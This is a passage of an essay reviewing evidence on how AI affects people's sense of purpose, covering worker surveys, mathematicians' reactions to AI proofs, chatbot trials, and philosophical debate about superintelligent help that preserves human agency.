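Julian Jacobs's *What is Work For?* (2026) reports on a survey of 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, of whom 7,106 had jobs. These workers were asked whether they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to 60% of their salary, with their benefits unchanged. Those who refused got higher offers, rising in steps to 120%. Anyone who turned down the final offer was giving up money to keep working, whereas a lottery winner can keep both the winnings and the job.

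A fifth of the workers turned it down, including 16% in Britain, about 18% in the United States and Denmark, and 29% in India, where graduates and office workers were heavily overrepresented in the online sample. Refusal was about as common among people on low incomes (21%) as high incomes (22%), and slightly less common among manual workers than office workers. These results suggest that people without prestigious jobs can be attached to their work too.

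But a slight majority of workers would have left for 80% of their pay, and about three-quarters would have left for 100%. Anyone who would leave for full pay must prefer what they would do instead. Many of the lottery winners who kept working might therefore have quit if keeping the job had meant giving up the prize.

Many people would apparently still do some kind of work if they left their jobs. Jacobs sorted workers by what they valued most in their jobs and asked what they would do if they could no longer do that job but still had an income. Among those who cared most about purpose, learning or contributing to society, 57% would volunteer or look after other people. Among those who cared most about status, 55% would start a business or look for another job. Only those who cared most about pay mostly wanted leisure, with 79% choosing to travel or effectively retire.

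Jacobs concludes that most people are attached to their work for reasons other than money, since only 26% of those he classified cared most about pay and benefits. That figure is probably too low. About a third of the people he classified gave their highest score to more than one motive, and he broke each tie in favour of the motive that fewer people had rated so highly. As a result, anyone who tied pay with another motive was counted under the other motive.

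Workers' motives also made only a modest difference to the payment they would accept to leave. Those who valued purpose and learning would typically leave for 80% of their salary, compared with 70% for those who valued pay. The gap was about two percentage points after Jacobs adjusted for income, occupation and other differences and excluded people who refused every offer. His full model explained only about 5% of the variation in what people would accept.

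People who thought AI was likely to replace them would accept less. They may have felt that the job was already losing its value, or that they should take the money while they could. Jacobs points out that there could be another cause. For instance, gloomy people might both expect to lose their jobs and settle for less.

All these offers were hypothetical, so they were easy to accept or refuse. Some of the fifth who refused may love their work, but others may have expected a pay rise or doubted that any government would keep paying them for life. Someone who happily agreed to leave might also miss the job a year or two later.

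### Guaranteed income and rich countries

To test a guaranteed income, Sarah Miller, Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 similar people $50 a month for comparison. Those who got the larger payment worked one or two hours less a week on average and spent most of the extra time on leisure. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but both improvements had gone by the second. Marinescu cites the trial as evidence that more income alone doesn't necessarily raise well-being in the long run.

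The trial's $1,000 a month wasn't enough to free most people from the need to work, and everyone knew that the payments would stop. The Swedish lottery winners got larger sums that they could keep, and their satisfaction rose for years. The trial shows that a modest, temporary income doesn't change people's lives very much. It is weak evidence about a permanent income that someone could live on, and most of the participants still had work to do.

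Comparisons between countries involve much larger differences in wealth, and those differences have lasted for generations. In the Gallup data that Stevenson presents, life satisfaction rises by roughly the same amount each time income doubles, with no clear ceiling. Yet people in rich countries report a lower sense of purpose. The Gallup survey also asks whether people did something interesting the day before, felt bored, or felt proud of something they had done, and the answers have little to do with national income.

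Stevenson concludes that income by itself does very little for purpose. She suggests that pursuing income could even reduce purpose by leaving less time for friends, church and volunteering. Americans spent an hour a day with friends in 2003 but 20 minutes in 2020, and most of the fall came before the pandemic.

Wealth from AI might be different, because people wouldn't have to give up their evenings to earn it. But they might not spend that time with one another. Americans saw less of their friends even though they could already afford to see them more often.

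### Choice, substitutes and social context

Chan and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, have tried to draw general lessons from this research. (Jacobs is also affiliated with the company, which supported his survey.) They searched academic databases, followed up the references in important papers, and searched again for groups and outcomes they had neglected. They prioritised meta-analyses, studies that followed people over time, and natural experiments such as lottery draws and plant closures. The research was too varied to combine statistically, and they acknowledge that their selection depends on judgement.

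The review concludes that how people fare without work depends mainly on three factors. The first is choice, both about whether to stop working and about what happens afterwards. The second is substitutes, meaning other activities that provide the structure, status and purpose a job would. The third is social context, which includes how strongly the people around them expect everyone to work and how well the state protects those who don't. Besides the groups already described, the review covers financially dependent spouses and citizens of the Gulf states, for whom choice and dependence are especially important.

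All three factors are plausible, but comparing retired people with unemployed people can't show how much each one matters, because the two groups typically differ in all three at once. A typical retired woman chose to stop working, has a garden and grandchildren to fill her week, and has neighbours who approve, while a typical unemployed man has none of these.

Some of the studies separate the factors better than others. The ten-country study suggests that social context alone can make a difference, and the refugee experiment isolated the effect of a substitute for ordinary employment. No study of comparable strength isolates choice. The evidence for choice comes mainly from comparing people who also differ in their health and plans, although Chan and colleagues put choice first in their advice.

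They also conclude that a basic income alone would fall well short, because it wouldn't replace the other benefits of work or protect people from dependence. They may be right, but they left out studies of basic income, partly because most people in those studies still work and need to. They inferred their conclusion from other groups, and it is strongest for places where people without jobs would still feel ashamed.

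The evidence on choice suggests a practical way to reduce the harm. If a slight majority of workers would leave for 80% of their pay, as Jacobs found, an employer that needed fewer people could begin by paying volunteers to go, so that fewer people would lose a job they wanted to keep. This would work only while somebody was willing to pay for it and some of the jobs remained.

Chan and colleagues think the most important limit of their review is that it relies on modern, largely post-industrial societies, where people grew up expecting to work and the alternatives to work depend on particular institutions. The review also leaves out poor countries where many people have long lacked formal jobs, and people who save hard to retire in their thirties or forties. Chan and colleagues argue that their evidence should still apply if AI takes jobs unevenly or within the next few decades, because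 most people's expectations would then be much like today's.

That reply is reasonable for shallow redundancy, but it doesn't extend to deep redundancy. A lottery winner who returns to his job still does work that somebody wants done. If he stays at home, he can live well only because other people grow his food and repair his car. When a retired grandmother looks after a toddler, her daughter can go to work. Stevenson notes that women whom employers once shut out of paid work found meaning in their families and communities, but even their households depended on them every day.

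The research on volunteering has the same limit. A retired nurse who spends two hours a week at a food bank packs parcels that might otherwise go out late. Under deep redundancy, the staff might still be glad to see her, but a machine would already have packed all the parcels.

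## How AI has affected people's sense of purpose so far

Some people already devote themselves to things that a machine does better. Chess players have done so for almost thirty years and Go players for about ten, while most research mathematicians have had only a few months to get used to it. These groups are small and unusual, but their experience is more relevant to AI than that of pensioners or lottery winners. Many more people use AI to draft emails or talk through their troubles, and researchers have begun to run experiments on how this affects them.

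### Chess and Go

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. People went on playing chess and, as Fortune (2026) notes, learned from the machine. The online chess site Chess.com passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022. Many of those accounts are idle, and the pandemic and a popular television drama brought in many of the players, so the figure doesn't show that computers made chess more attractive. But the game's continued popularity is evidence against the view that a superior machine ruins an activity for people.

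Professional chess players may have lost more than amateurs. Burke (2026) complains in *What if Everything Goes Right?* that top-level chess has in many ways become the art of imitating a machine, because players have to study the moves that computer programs recommend. That may well make their preparation duller, but grandmasters still have to beat their opponents without help, so the aim of the game hasn't changed.

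Lee Sedol, the Go champion who felt that his world had collapsed, lost four of five games to AlphaGo in March 2016 but kept competing for more than three years. When he retired in November 2019, he told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the top player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". In a 2024 interview with The New York Times, he said that he had stopped enjoying the game and that people were less in awe of human creativity. He had also fallen out with South Korea's professional players' association, so AI may not have been his only reason for retiring. Still, he seems to have cared about being the best and making something original, and a machine could threaten both much more than it could threaten the pleasure of a close game or of other players' company.

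Most other professionals carried on, and they got better. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of human moves rose significantly after programs overtook the best players. Players also tried more moves that nobody had made before, and those moves tended to be good. So a superior machine didn't make them passive, contrary to what Danaher's argument about moral patients might lead one to expect. But the study didn't measure motivation, and people can play better while enjoying the game less.

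Games are a favourable case for preserving people's sense of purpose because their rules exclude machines. A mathematician usually wants to know whether something is true, and no rule stops a machine from answering the question first.

### Mathematicians after the summer of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a longstanding idea in algebra, with an equation short enough to fit in a tweet. On September 8 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize, and on October 6 it released hundreds more results at once. In November the number theorist Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude for about six weeks, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), an article in Chinese, reports that an Italian mathematician who had worked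 alone on the hypothesis for nearly twelve years then hurriedly released his unfinished manuscript.

Many mathematicians responded with grief. After the September announcement, Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas wrote that he didn't expect ever again to be "actually needed to prove" a theorem (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?*, 2026). Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, cried after the October release and woke his daughter. "They have annihilated my field of research," he said. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) quotes both him and Steven Strogatz of Cornell, who described "enormous grief" and was disoriented on some days and exhilarated on others.

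All three men are well established, and Strogatz is 67. They are unlikely to be grieving over their wages or standing, as an unemployed man might, because AI hasn't taken either. Aaronson described no longer being needed, which is very close to what the argument from agency predicts. His remark is an unusually clear example of a person losing one source of purpose while keeping his job, income and colleagues.

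Duminil-Copin has described how he benefited from a problem he never solved. As a young man, he tried repeatedly to prove a conjecture in percolation theory, which studies how connected paths form in random networks. According to 新智元's *菲尔兹奖得主深夜痛哭，吵醒女儿！数学家的体面，被AI一夜撕碎* (2026), a Chinese account of what he wrote, he met one of his main collaborators while working on a simplified version of the problem and began working with another while attempting a similar problem about magnets. Ideas from the failed attempts later helped him make other discoveries. He compares an open problem to a lighthouse at night, which people walk towards, learning to find their way and meeting others as they go.

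He got a great deal from a problem he never solved, so his account fits the idea that purpose depends more on a chance of success than on success itself. It also suggests that AI could take more from young mathematicians than credit for a theorem. The October release covered sixteen problems he cared about, in more than 3,500 pages, and for a time he didn't know where to start reading.

A beginner could work on a solved problem without looking up the answer, as students do with exercises, and she might learn as much and make the same friends. But probably few people would spend years on an exercise, and a collaborator might reasonably ask why they shouldn't just look up the answer.

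In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, admits to fearing for his own job. But he argues that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand and explore the subject, and shouldn't keep problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working. If the purpose of mathematics is to enlarge public knowledge, he is surely right. However, his argument doesn't reassure people whose sense of purpose came from adding to that knowledge themselves.

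### Mathematicians who are more hopeful

Some mathematicians expect to enjoy their work more. In *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Sergiu Klainerman describes a constant dialogue with AI, which explains papers, checks calculations and tries out approaches he suggests. He would welcome a system that could turn an idea into a complete proof, because he could then concentrate on what he enjoys most, finding the concepts that unify what he knows. He never saw theorem proving as the main purpose of mathematics. The geometer Shing-Tung Yau called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a good omen, as DeepTech reports, and expects taste in choosing problems to become people's most irreplaceable ability.

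Their optimism depends on people continuing to do that part of the work. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and announced the same day that he was joining OpenAI, predicts that within a few years AI will also be better than mathematicians at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions. Klainerman calls that prediction irresponsible, partly because it demoralises the young. But it could still be correct, in which case Klainerman may eventually lose the part of the work he enjoys most as well.

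Others value the activity itself. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) argues that nobody would stay in the profession if they didn't find doing mathematics satisfying, though its author shares the excitement and the grief. Fortune quotes the Columbia mathematician Michael Harris, who considers mathematics one of the last examples of unalienated labour, a field where people can earn a living "by playing". If people do mathematics for this reason, they could carry on much as chess players have. But they might find it harder to earn a living, since governments fund mathematics mainly because they expect something in return.

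Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose a remedy in *Mathematics of the Future*. They want mathematicians to replace an "ownership culture", built on who proved what first, with one that honours deep understanding, judgment and the care of a shared body of knowledge. The pension studies give some reason to think that changing a norm like this can make people feel better even if nothing else changes. It is unclear whether most mathematicians would want the resulting job.

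An AI solution can also be a relief. Miek Messerschmidt of the University of the Witwatersrand gave Claude a problem that had stumped him, and it found the answer within 30 minutes. He told Coda Story that he was relieved not to spend more time on a dead end, but disconcerted by how much the system could do so quickly. He had asked for help with one problem and presumably had others, so his position was quite different from that of someone who sees a whole field solved. By contrast, tasmin wrote in *Mathematicians need to act* that a result on Ramsey numbers, which cost about $2,000 in computing, "ruined my morning".

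### A survey of young mathematicians

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, about 85% of them graduate students and the rest postdocs. Of those who answered, 69.9% said that over the last couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

The answers on motivation are more relevant to purpose. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 77% of respondents felt less motivated to do research because of AI, while 10% felt more motivated. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.5% would be unhappy if an AI solved a problem they had worked on, even though they had chosen these problems because they wanted to know the answers. About a third would be very unhappy, and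 only six people would be very happy.

The percentages are probably higher than they would be among all young mathematicians. Brandenberger and colleagues warn that the survey isn't scientifically rigorous. It spread through departmental mailing lists and group chats, so upset people may have been more likely to fill it in, and it opened only nine days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. But nearly all the answers came in before the October release, and that release may have made the mood worse.

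A loss of purpose is also hard to separate from fear about jobs. More than three-quarters of respondents expected AI to make a permanent academic post harder to get. One pointed out that a university could give a professor $2,000 worth of AI use instead of paying a postdoc $40,000 a year. Someone who sees no future in a career may well lose interest in it, as people did long before AI.

One question partly avoids this problem by asking people whether they would still want a career in mathematics if the main creative task became "proof digestion", which means understanding existing proofs and explaining them through talks, survey articles and textbooks. According to DeepTech, more than half would rather leave. Because the career still exists in this scenario and only the work changes, these answers are better evidence that many respondents want to make discoveries themselves. Money may still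 have influenced the answers, since some respondents doubted that anyone would pay for such work for long.

The result is puzzling at first, because the respondents' favourite things about mathematics were understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, with solving problems third. People who mainly want to understand might be expected to enjoy digesting proofs. One respondent explained the difficulty by comparing an AI proof to a sound bridge that appears between two mountain peaks. Someone who has never touched the rock in the valley won't know why the bridge has to be there. If that is right, effort is part of how people come to understand, and an AI that saves them the effort may also take away some of the understanding. This is an empirical claim about learning, however, and a better explanation might one day prove it wrong.

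In the comments, one respondent said they had published a couple of papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs an AI had found. They considered the papers good for a CV but were "not proud of them". Bradford's theory of achievement predicts this reaction, since the respondent had supplied little of the effort. Another worried that papers written before AI now seemed less valuable, because a machine could perhaps produce many of them in one attempt. On Bradford's account that worry is a mistake, since those papers took countless hours and still count as achievements. But it shows that AI can change how people feel about work they did without it.

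The mathematicians' responses so far moderately support O'Brien's claim that the mere existence of better systems can damage work that people value for its own sake, but they don't show that the damage lasts. *The summer AI ate math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Terence Tao told the field's main congress in July that its members needed to ask why they do mathematics. These respondents had had a few weeks to consider a question like that, while Kasparov's contemporaries had years.

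Mathematicians may also be unusual in having built their lives around one difficult pursuit. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Howlett that they may be "the canary in the coal mine" for many other professions. This is plausible for scientists and perhaps for writers, but less so for the many workers who told Jacobs they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income.

### Motivation in ordinary work

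Most people who use AI at work give it part of a task and then move on to something else. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments on this pattern, with 3,562 people. Participants did an ordinary professional task, such as writing a post or an email, either with a chatbot or alone. Everyone then did a different task without help. The researchers asked participants about their interest in the work, their boredom and their sense of control.

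People who used AI did better on the first task, but the advantage disappeared when they then worked alone. Between the two tasks, their intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by about 20%. Both changed much less among people who worked alone throughout. The AI users did feel more in control once they were working by themselves.

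These findings only partly fit the argument from agency. The rise in participants' sense of control suggests that working with AI had made them feel less responsible for the result. But if control were all that mattered, they should have enjoyed the second task more, and they enjoyed it less. A simpler explanation is that working alone feels more tedious to people who have just had AI's help than to people who have worked alone throughout. That doesn't necessarily mean they care less about the result.

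The tasks were also short, and an experimenter had chosen them. A drop in interest over one session is weak evidence about whether people would lose a purpose they had held for years. The drop would matter more if it happened every day, since someone who finds unaided work a little duller each time may stop doing it altogether. That would be the wasting muscle Danaher describes, but single-session experiments can't detect it.

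### Whether AI takes the meaningful tasks

AI's effect on purpose at work also depends on which tasks it takes over. If it removes the paperwork, people may find their jobs more meaningful. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers to rate a total of 171 tasks from their own occupations on five signs of pointlessness from David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", such as whether anything important would change if the worker stopped doing the task. Processing loan applications scored as fairly pointless, while planning fundraising events did not.

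The more pointless a task felt, the more workers wanted AI to do it. For each standard deviation increase in pointlessness, their desire for AI to do the task was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. They also thought AI would need less of their help with the pointless tasks. A worker's ratings can differ a lot within one job. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful but recording patients' vital signs less meaningful.

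If companies automated work according to these preferences, people would keep the parts of their jobs that gave them the most purpose. But workers don't usually decide what a company automates, and AI may be better at the parts they would like to keep. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compared 417 occupations using estimates from 2013 and 2023 of how easily machines could do the work. In the 2013 estimates, the most exposed jobs tended to be those that people found less satisfying and less meaningful. In the 2023 estimates, which take language models into account, that relationship weakened or even reversed. Teachers, therapists and senior executives were among those whose tasks AI might take over.

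This is a problem for the hopeful reading of the retirement research, which found that people with dull jobs gained purpose when they retired. That reading assumed that machines would take the dullest jobs first. However, O'Neill and colleagues measured exposure, an estimate of what AI could do. A therapist whose notes AI writes up counts as exposed even if she spends more time with her patients as a result. Ghia and colleagues measured what workers want. Neither study recorded which tasks AI had taken over, so it remains unclear whether people's jobs have so far become more or less meaningful.

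### Chatbots as therapists and companions

People who expect AI to restore purpose imagine it helping people rather than competing with them. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best trial so far of a chatbot as a therapist. Its developers trained the chatbot, Therabot, on conversations that followed established forms of therapy. The 210 participants had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Researchers randomly assigned 106 to get access to Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list.

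After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points among Therabot's users with depression and by 2.6 points among those on the waiting list, on a scale that goes up to 27. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points respectively. The effect sizes for depression were large, between 0.85 and 0.90, and the other two groups of patients also improved. People used Therabot for more than six hours on average, and they rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist.

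The comparison with a waiting list probably makes Therabot look more effective than it is, since therapies that people deliver to increase meaning also looked much better when compared with no specific treatment than with another treatment. A trial comparing Therabot with a friendly chatbot that had no training in therapy would show how much Therabot's training in therapy contributed.

The Therabot trial didn't measure purpose. People who are less depressed tend to report more purpose, so some of Therabot's users may well have gained purpose. But a person can recover from depression and still have nothing in particular to do.

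Chatbots might also provide company, but the evidence for this is less encouraging. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

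People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. Those assigned to personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but also tended to be less dependent. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one makes people lonelier. The evidence on heavy use is weaker still, because people weren't assigned to it and lonely people may simply have talked to the chatbot more.

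Neither trial has shown an AI restoring anyone's sense of purpose. Therabot relieved symptoms, and the ChatGPT trial was about loneliness and dependence. A direct test would have to recruit people who had lost an aim, whether or not they were ill, and find out some months later whether they had a new one and what they were doing to pursue it. The young mathematicians would be suitable participants. A chatbot might well make them less anxious, but the problems they had been working on would already have been solved, so the researchers would need to ask what they had decided to do instead.

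## Whether an AI could help without taking over

An AI that understood the young mathematicians well would know that many of them wanted to find the proofs themselves, and it could leave some problems for them. This is probably the best reply to the argument from agency, because it accepts most of that argument. If people need to make decisions and struggle with things, an AI would help them more by holding back than by doing everything for them.

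In *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?*, Nate Soares (2023) gives a short version of this reply. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. People often tell him that a life without problems would be terrible, and he agrees. He thinks an AI that gave everyone whatever they asked for could take the joy and meaning out of life. He guesses that a good future would leave people "real decisions that have real consequences", chances to fail and obstacles to overcome, but would end a lot of senseless death and prevent anyone from suffering something horrific and irreversible because of a brief lapse of judgement.

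Soares doesn't try to specify what people need because he expects any list to be wrong, even one from today's best philosophers. He hopes instead that developers can eventually build an AI that cares about the same things people do, but he says nobody should attempt this with the first powerful systems. So he describes an ideal helper but gives no reason to expect one soon.

### Help that leaves the outcome open

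Soares draws on "fun theory", which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the same institute, set out in a series of essays in 2008 and 2009. The theory is about what would make life good once most of today's troubles were gone. In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), which summarizes the series, Yudkowsky writes that people should make their own destinies and grow stronger over time. He also advises trying to improve life by changing people's surroundings before altering their minds.

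In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky explains why powerful help could be dangerous. Human helpers can't predict or steer anyone's life precisely, so the people they help still have plenty to do. A superintelligence might steer someone's life so well that the person's choices no longer affected how it turned out. Even if those choices still had an effect, someone who felt sure of being rescued might stop trying, as some children of very rich parents do.

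He gives the example of an AI that wants a man to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750 by his own efforts, so it gives him $250. He seems to have earned nearly all of his money, but if he had been going to do nothing, the AI would have given him the whole million, so his work made no difference to what he ended up with. If the AI instead gives him $1,000,000 whatever he does, and he still earns his $999,750, he receives 4,000 times as much help, yet every dollar he earns makes him a dollar richer.

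Yudkowsky leans towards thinking that the larger gift interferes less with the man's life. He suspects that even how the AI reached its decision may matter. One reader replied that what matters is what the AI would have done if the man had worked harder or less hard. The reader's criterion is easier to apply, because people could partly check it by watching how the AI treats those who try and those who don't.

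Yudkowsky bases his own proposal on legal precedent. Courts follow earlier rulings, even imperfect ones, so that people can predict decisions and plan accordingly. Similarly, a superintelligence might give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to understand, and otherwise leave them alone. He points out that people don't pray to gravity to make an exception for their aeroplane, because they know that gravity doesn't adapt to anyone. They learn how it works and use it.

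A reader of Soares's essay suggested instead that a superintelligence should think like a game developer. It would learn how difficult each person wants life to be, and adjust the world so that they could reach any goal with a satisfying amount of effort. This has some of the same problems as the $250 gift. A climber's effort would still matter, but the AI would have decided beforehand how much she needed. If she learned that it had adjusted the mountain to suit her ability, she might be less proud of reaching the top.

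Fixed rules avoid this, but an AI that follows a rule without exceptions will sometimes let a person ruin their life when it could easily have prevented that. Rules that protected people from most disasters might be too complicated for anyone to follow, which is Yudkowsky's complaint about modern legal systems.

### Obstacles that an AI could remove

People would also know that the AI could step in at any time, which might spoil the challenge. Yudkowsky himself warns that offering people a way round a challenge makes it feel less real, even if they never take it. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), he discusses Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which people live in great comfort among vastly superior AIs called Minds. The Minds don't need the people, he writes, "and yet the humans need to be needed". He doubts that people could find meaning in "cute little roles" that any Mind could instantly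 fill better. He would either keep superintelligences away from the things people do, or give people different emotions. Giving people different emotions would mean changing their brains, which raises the same doubts as any other change to the brain.

Cordasco and Véliz make a similar argument about jobs. They define self-esteem as pride in one's attainments or advantages. People get it from work by supporting a family, winning recognition, using a rare ability, or serving some greater good. Suppose a government lets companies develop AI but keeps it out of any job where it would threaten the workers' sense of who they are. A janitor proud of supporting his family knows that a machine would clean better and that a basic income could support them anyway. A radiologist proud of catching cancers early knows that a machine would catch more of them, and she might even feel obliged to campaign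 for it to replace her.

Cordasco and Véliz argue that the janitor now has his job as a "favor", and that depending on a favour can be humiliating, even if he still cleans the building and his wages still feed his children. They also argue that self-esteem is valuable in itself only if it rests on true beliefs. The radiologist might persuade herself that patients need her empathy, because people are good at flattering themselves, but Cordasco and Véliz compare her to someone who enters Nozick's experience machine to feel essential. Stopping AI development would avoid these problems, because nobody would know that a machine could do better. But they think that countries would never agree to it and that it would keep many people in jobs they dislike.

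Their argument does not apply to some kinds of pride. They accept that Sherlock Holmes could still enjoy hard cases, and that mastering something is fulfilling even if a machine does it better. They also say that their argument rests on intuition, and there is some evidence that jobs created for people can be good for them. During the Great Depression, the American government created the Civilian Conservation Corps to give unemployed young men work on the land. Chan and colleagues cite a study that found taking part lengthened men's lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6%. We can learn little about pride from the study, and no machine was available to do the work better. Still, it suggests that people can benefit from a job created partly for their sake, and that the janitor's trouble is mainly that nobody needs his work.

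The same trouble affects the obstacles that Soares wants to keep. If an AI refused to cure a disease so that doctors had something to do, patients would suffer and the doctors would know why. Soares would have the AI cure it. But a kind AI has most reason to remove the obstacles with the highest stakes, so the ones it left would tend to be those where failure did little harm. Parents make a similar choice when they let a child struggle with her homework but rescue her from deep water. The child still has good reason to do the homework, because one day her parents won't be there to help. Under deep redundancy, people would lack that reason because the AI would always be there.

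Some decisions, such as whom to marry and perhaps how a town should govern itself, are different because an AI would spoil them by making them for people. Leaving them to people is therefore not a favour. Cordasco and Véliz's own alternative to work relies heavily on such decisions. It combines a life of play, which they take from Suits, with a "life of excellence", in which people put their effort into being good friends, parents and citizens. People with more free time could, for example, sit in citizens' assemblies.

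They don't expect AI to compete much in friendship, since it can't share the experience of good Italian food or a painful breakup. That may be too confident. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that many people find AI easier to talk to about personal problems than a therapist. He adds that his sister, who was ill during a pregnancy, thought Anthropic's AI had a better bedside manner than her doctors. Plenty of people with no connection to the company feel the same. If a friend mostly wants a patient listener, AI may be better at that too.

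### Created purposes, traditions and places without rescue

In several of his suggestions, Bostrom tries to avoid the problem by finding things that an AI couldn't do for people even if it didn't hold back. The Independent reports that he calls one of these "sociocultural entanglement", which includes caring for someone you love or making them a present by hand. Arena Magazine mentions another, the "gift of purpose", which a person receives when a friend needs their help and nobody else's will do.

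The handmade present is a convincing source of purpose. A machine could knit a better scarf, but a grandmother may want the one her grandson knitted, and nobody invented that wish to keep him busy. The pledge to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest is less convincing because its whole point is to give the friend something to do, which leaves the climber in much the same position as the janitor. Scott Alexander's more natural version, in Astral Codex Ten, is a sporting event that the player's community cares about, like the World Cup, where the fans have real hopes that they didn't adopt for the player's benefit.

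These purposes last only while people still want things from one another. Yudkowsky warns against giving people artificially perfect romantic partners, because life would become simpler and poorer if people had less need to deal with each other. Someone who got all the affection she wanted from an AI might not care who had knitted her scarf.

Traditions do better in that respect. Alexander imagines a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, and a machine can't do that for them. Her wish doesn't depend on anyone alive needing a purpose. Religious ritual is similar, but he worries that a superintelligence might find out which religion is true. If none were, believers would have no reason to continue their rituals, and if one were, he thinks going to church would be like doing one's taxes. The second worry is less convincing, since many believers are already certain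 and don't worship that way.

A more ordinary limit is that people have to inherit a tradition or come to believe in it. Cordasco and Véliz's objection would apply to a ritual that an AI designed to give people something to do, at least until a few generations had made it their own. A practice like remembering a grandmother also takes up very little of most people's week.

The zones where no rescue comes address Yudkowsky's worry about a way round the challenge by removing the way round. Alexander asks what should happen if a climber falls into a crevasse there and shouts that she has changed her mind. If she can call the machines with a safe word, she had a way out all along. If she can't, somebody has to decide whether the law should let people enter on those terms. Such a zone also allows a small mistake to have a horrific and irreversible result, which Soares hoped to end. Mountaineers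 accept that risk today, so consent may be enough to justify it. But most people have never needed mortal danger to have a purpose, and few would want to face it every week.

Alexander also thinks knowledge alone could ruin some challenges. If a computer could predict from someone's genes and training plan exactly how much they would lift in two years, weightlifting would hardly be a sport. The zones would then have to keep out knowledge as well as rescuers. He suggests politics might be a better source of meaning, since people would still have to settle questions like the one about safe words. An AI could recommend an answer, but people might reasonably insist on deciding for themselves because they would have to live with the result.

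### Depending on the helper

Even if people's purposes were their own, they could come to rely on an AI so heavily that they couldn't leave it or object to what it did. Chan and colleagues look for evidence about this among people who depend on a spouse or a state for money. One study they cite found that financially independent women were better able to leave unhappy marriages, but women who were satisfied with their marriages were no more likely to divorce if they were financially independent. When couples divorce after the age of 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%. Many of the women had given up paid work to raise children.

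Dependence needn't feel bad while it lasts. In a study of mothers, how well they fared depended most on whether their situation matched their wishes. Those who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worst, even compared with those who worked for the money and would rather have been at home. So a mother who prefers to be at home may be content for twenty years and realize how dependent she was only when the marriage ends.

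Something similar happened in the Gulf, where in 2001 most states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates about 90%. The jobs were secure and well paid, with light workloads. Public employees in Arab countries report more happiness and life satisfaction than private employees, and many young people stayed unemployed while they waited for a government post. Some of these citizens presumably knew that the state was sharing out oil money through their salaries, so their contentment counts a little against Cordasco and Véliz. But the pay may explain much of it, and people can be content with a job without being proud of it.

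After oil prices crashed in 2014, governments tried to move citizens into private jobs. This was hard, partly because people were used to higher wages. When the public pushed back against cuts to subsidies on necessities, governments often responded with more repression.

Neither group depended on anyone for a purpose, and a wife with no income may have plenty to aim for. Still, the comparison shows that people can report high well-being while they lose the power to leave or complain. A company that ran an AI helper could raise its price, change it or shut it down. The Hungarian translator would hardly notice any of these changes if he knew how to run his poetry group himself, but he might lose his purpose the same day if he relied on the AI to choose each week's poem, write his introductions and coax him out of bed.

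In his January 2026 essay, Amodei asks whether people could end up "puppeted" by AI systems that watch their every move and tell them exactly what to do and say. They might have a "good" life, but "one that lacks freedom or any pride of accomplishment". He includes this extreme case in a list of things that might go wrong and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

People could come to live this way without anyone forcing them. A man might follow an AI's advice about an email, then about a job interview, then about an argument with his wife, and be better off each time. He would have agreed to each piece of advice without agreeing to live that way. By Bradford's standard, he would also have achieved very little, because he wouldn't understand why his actions worked.

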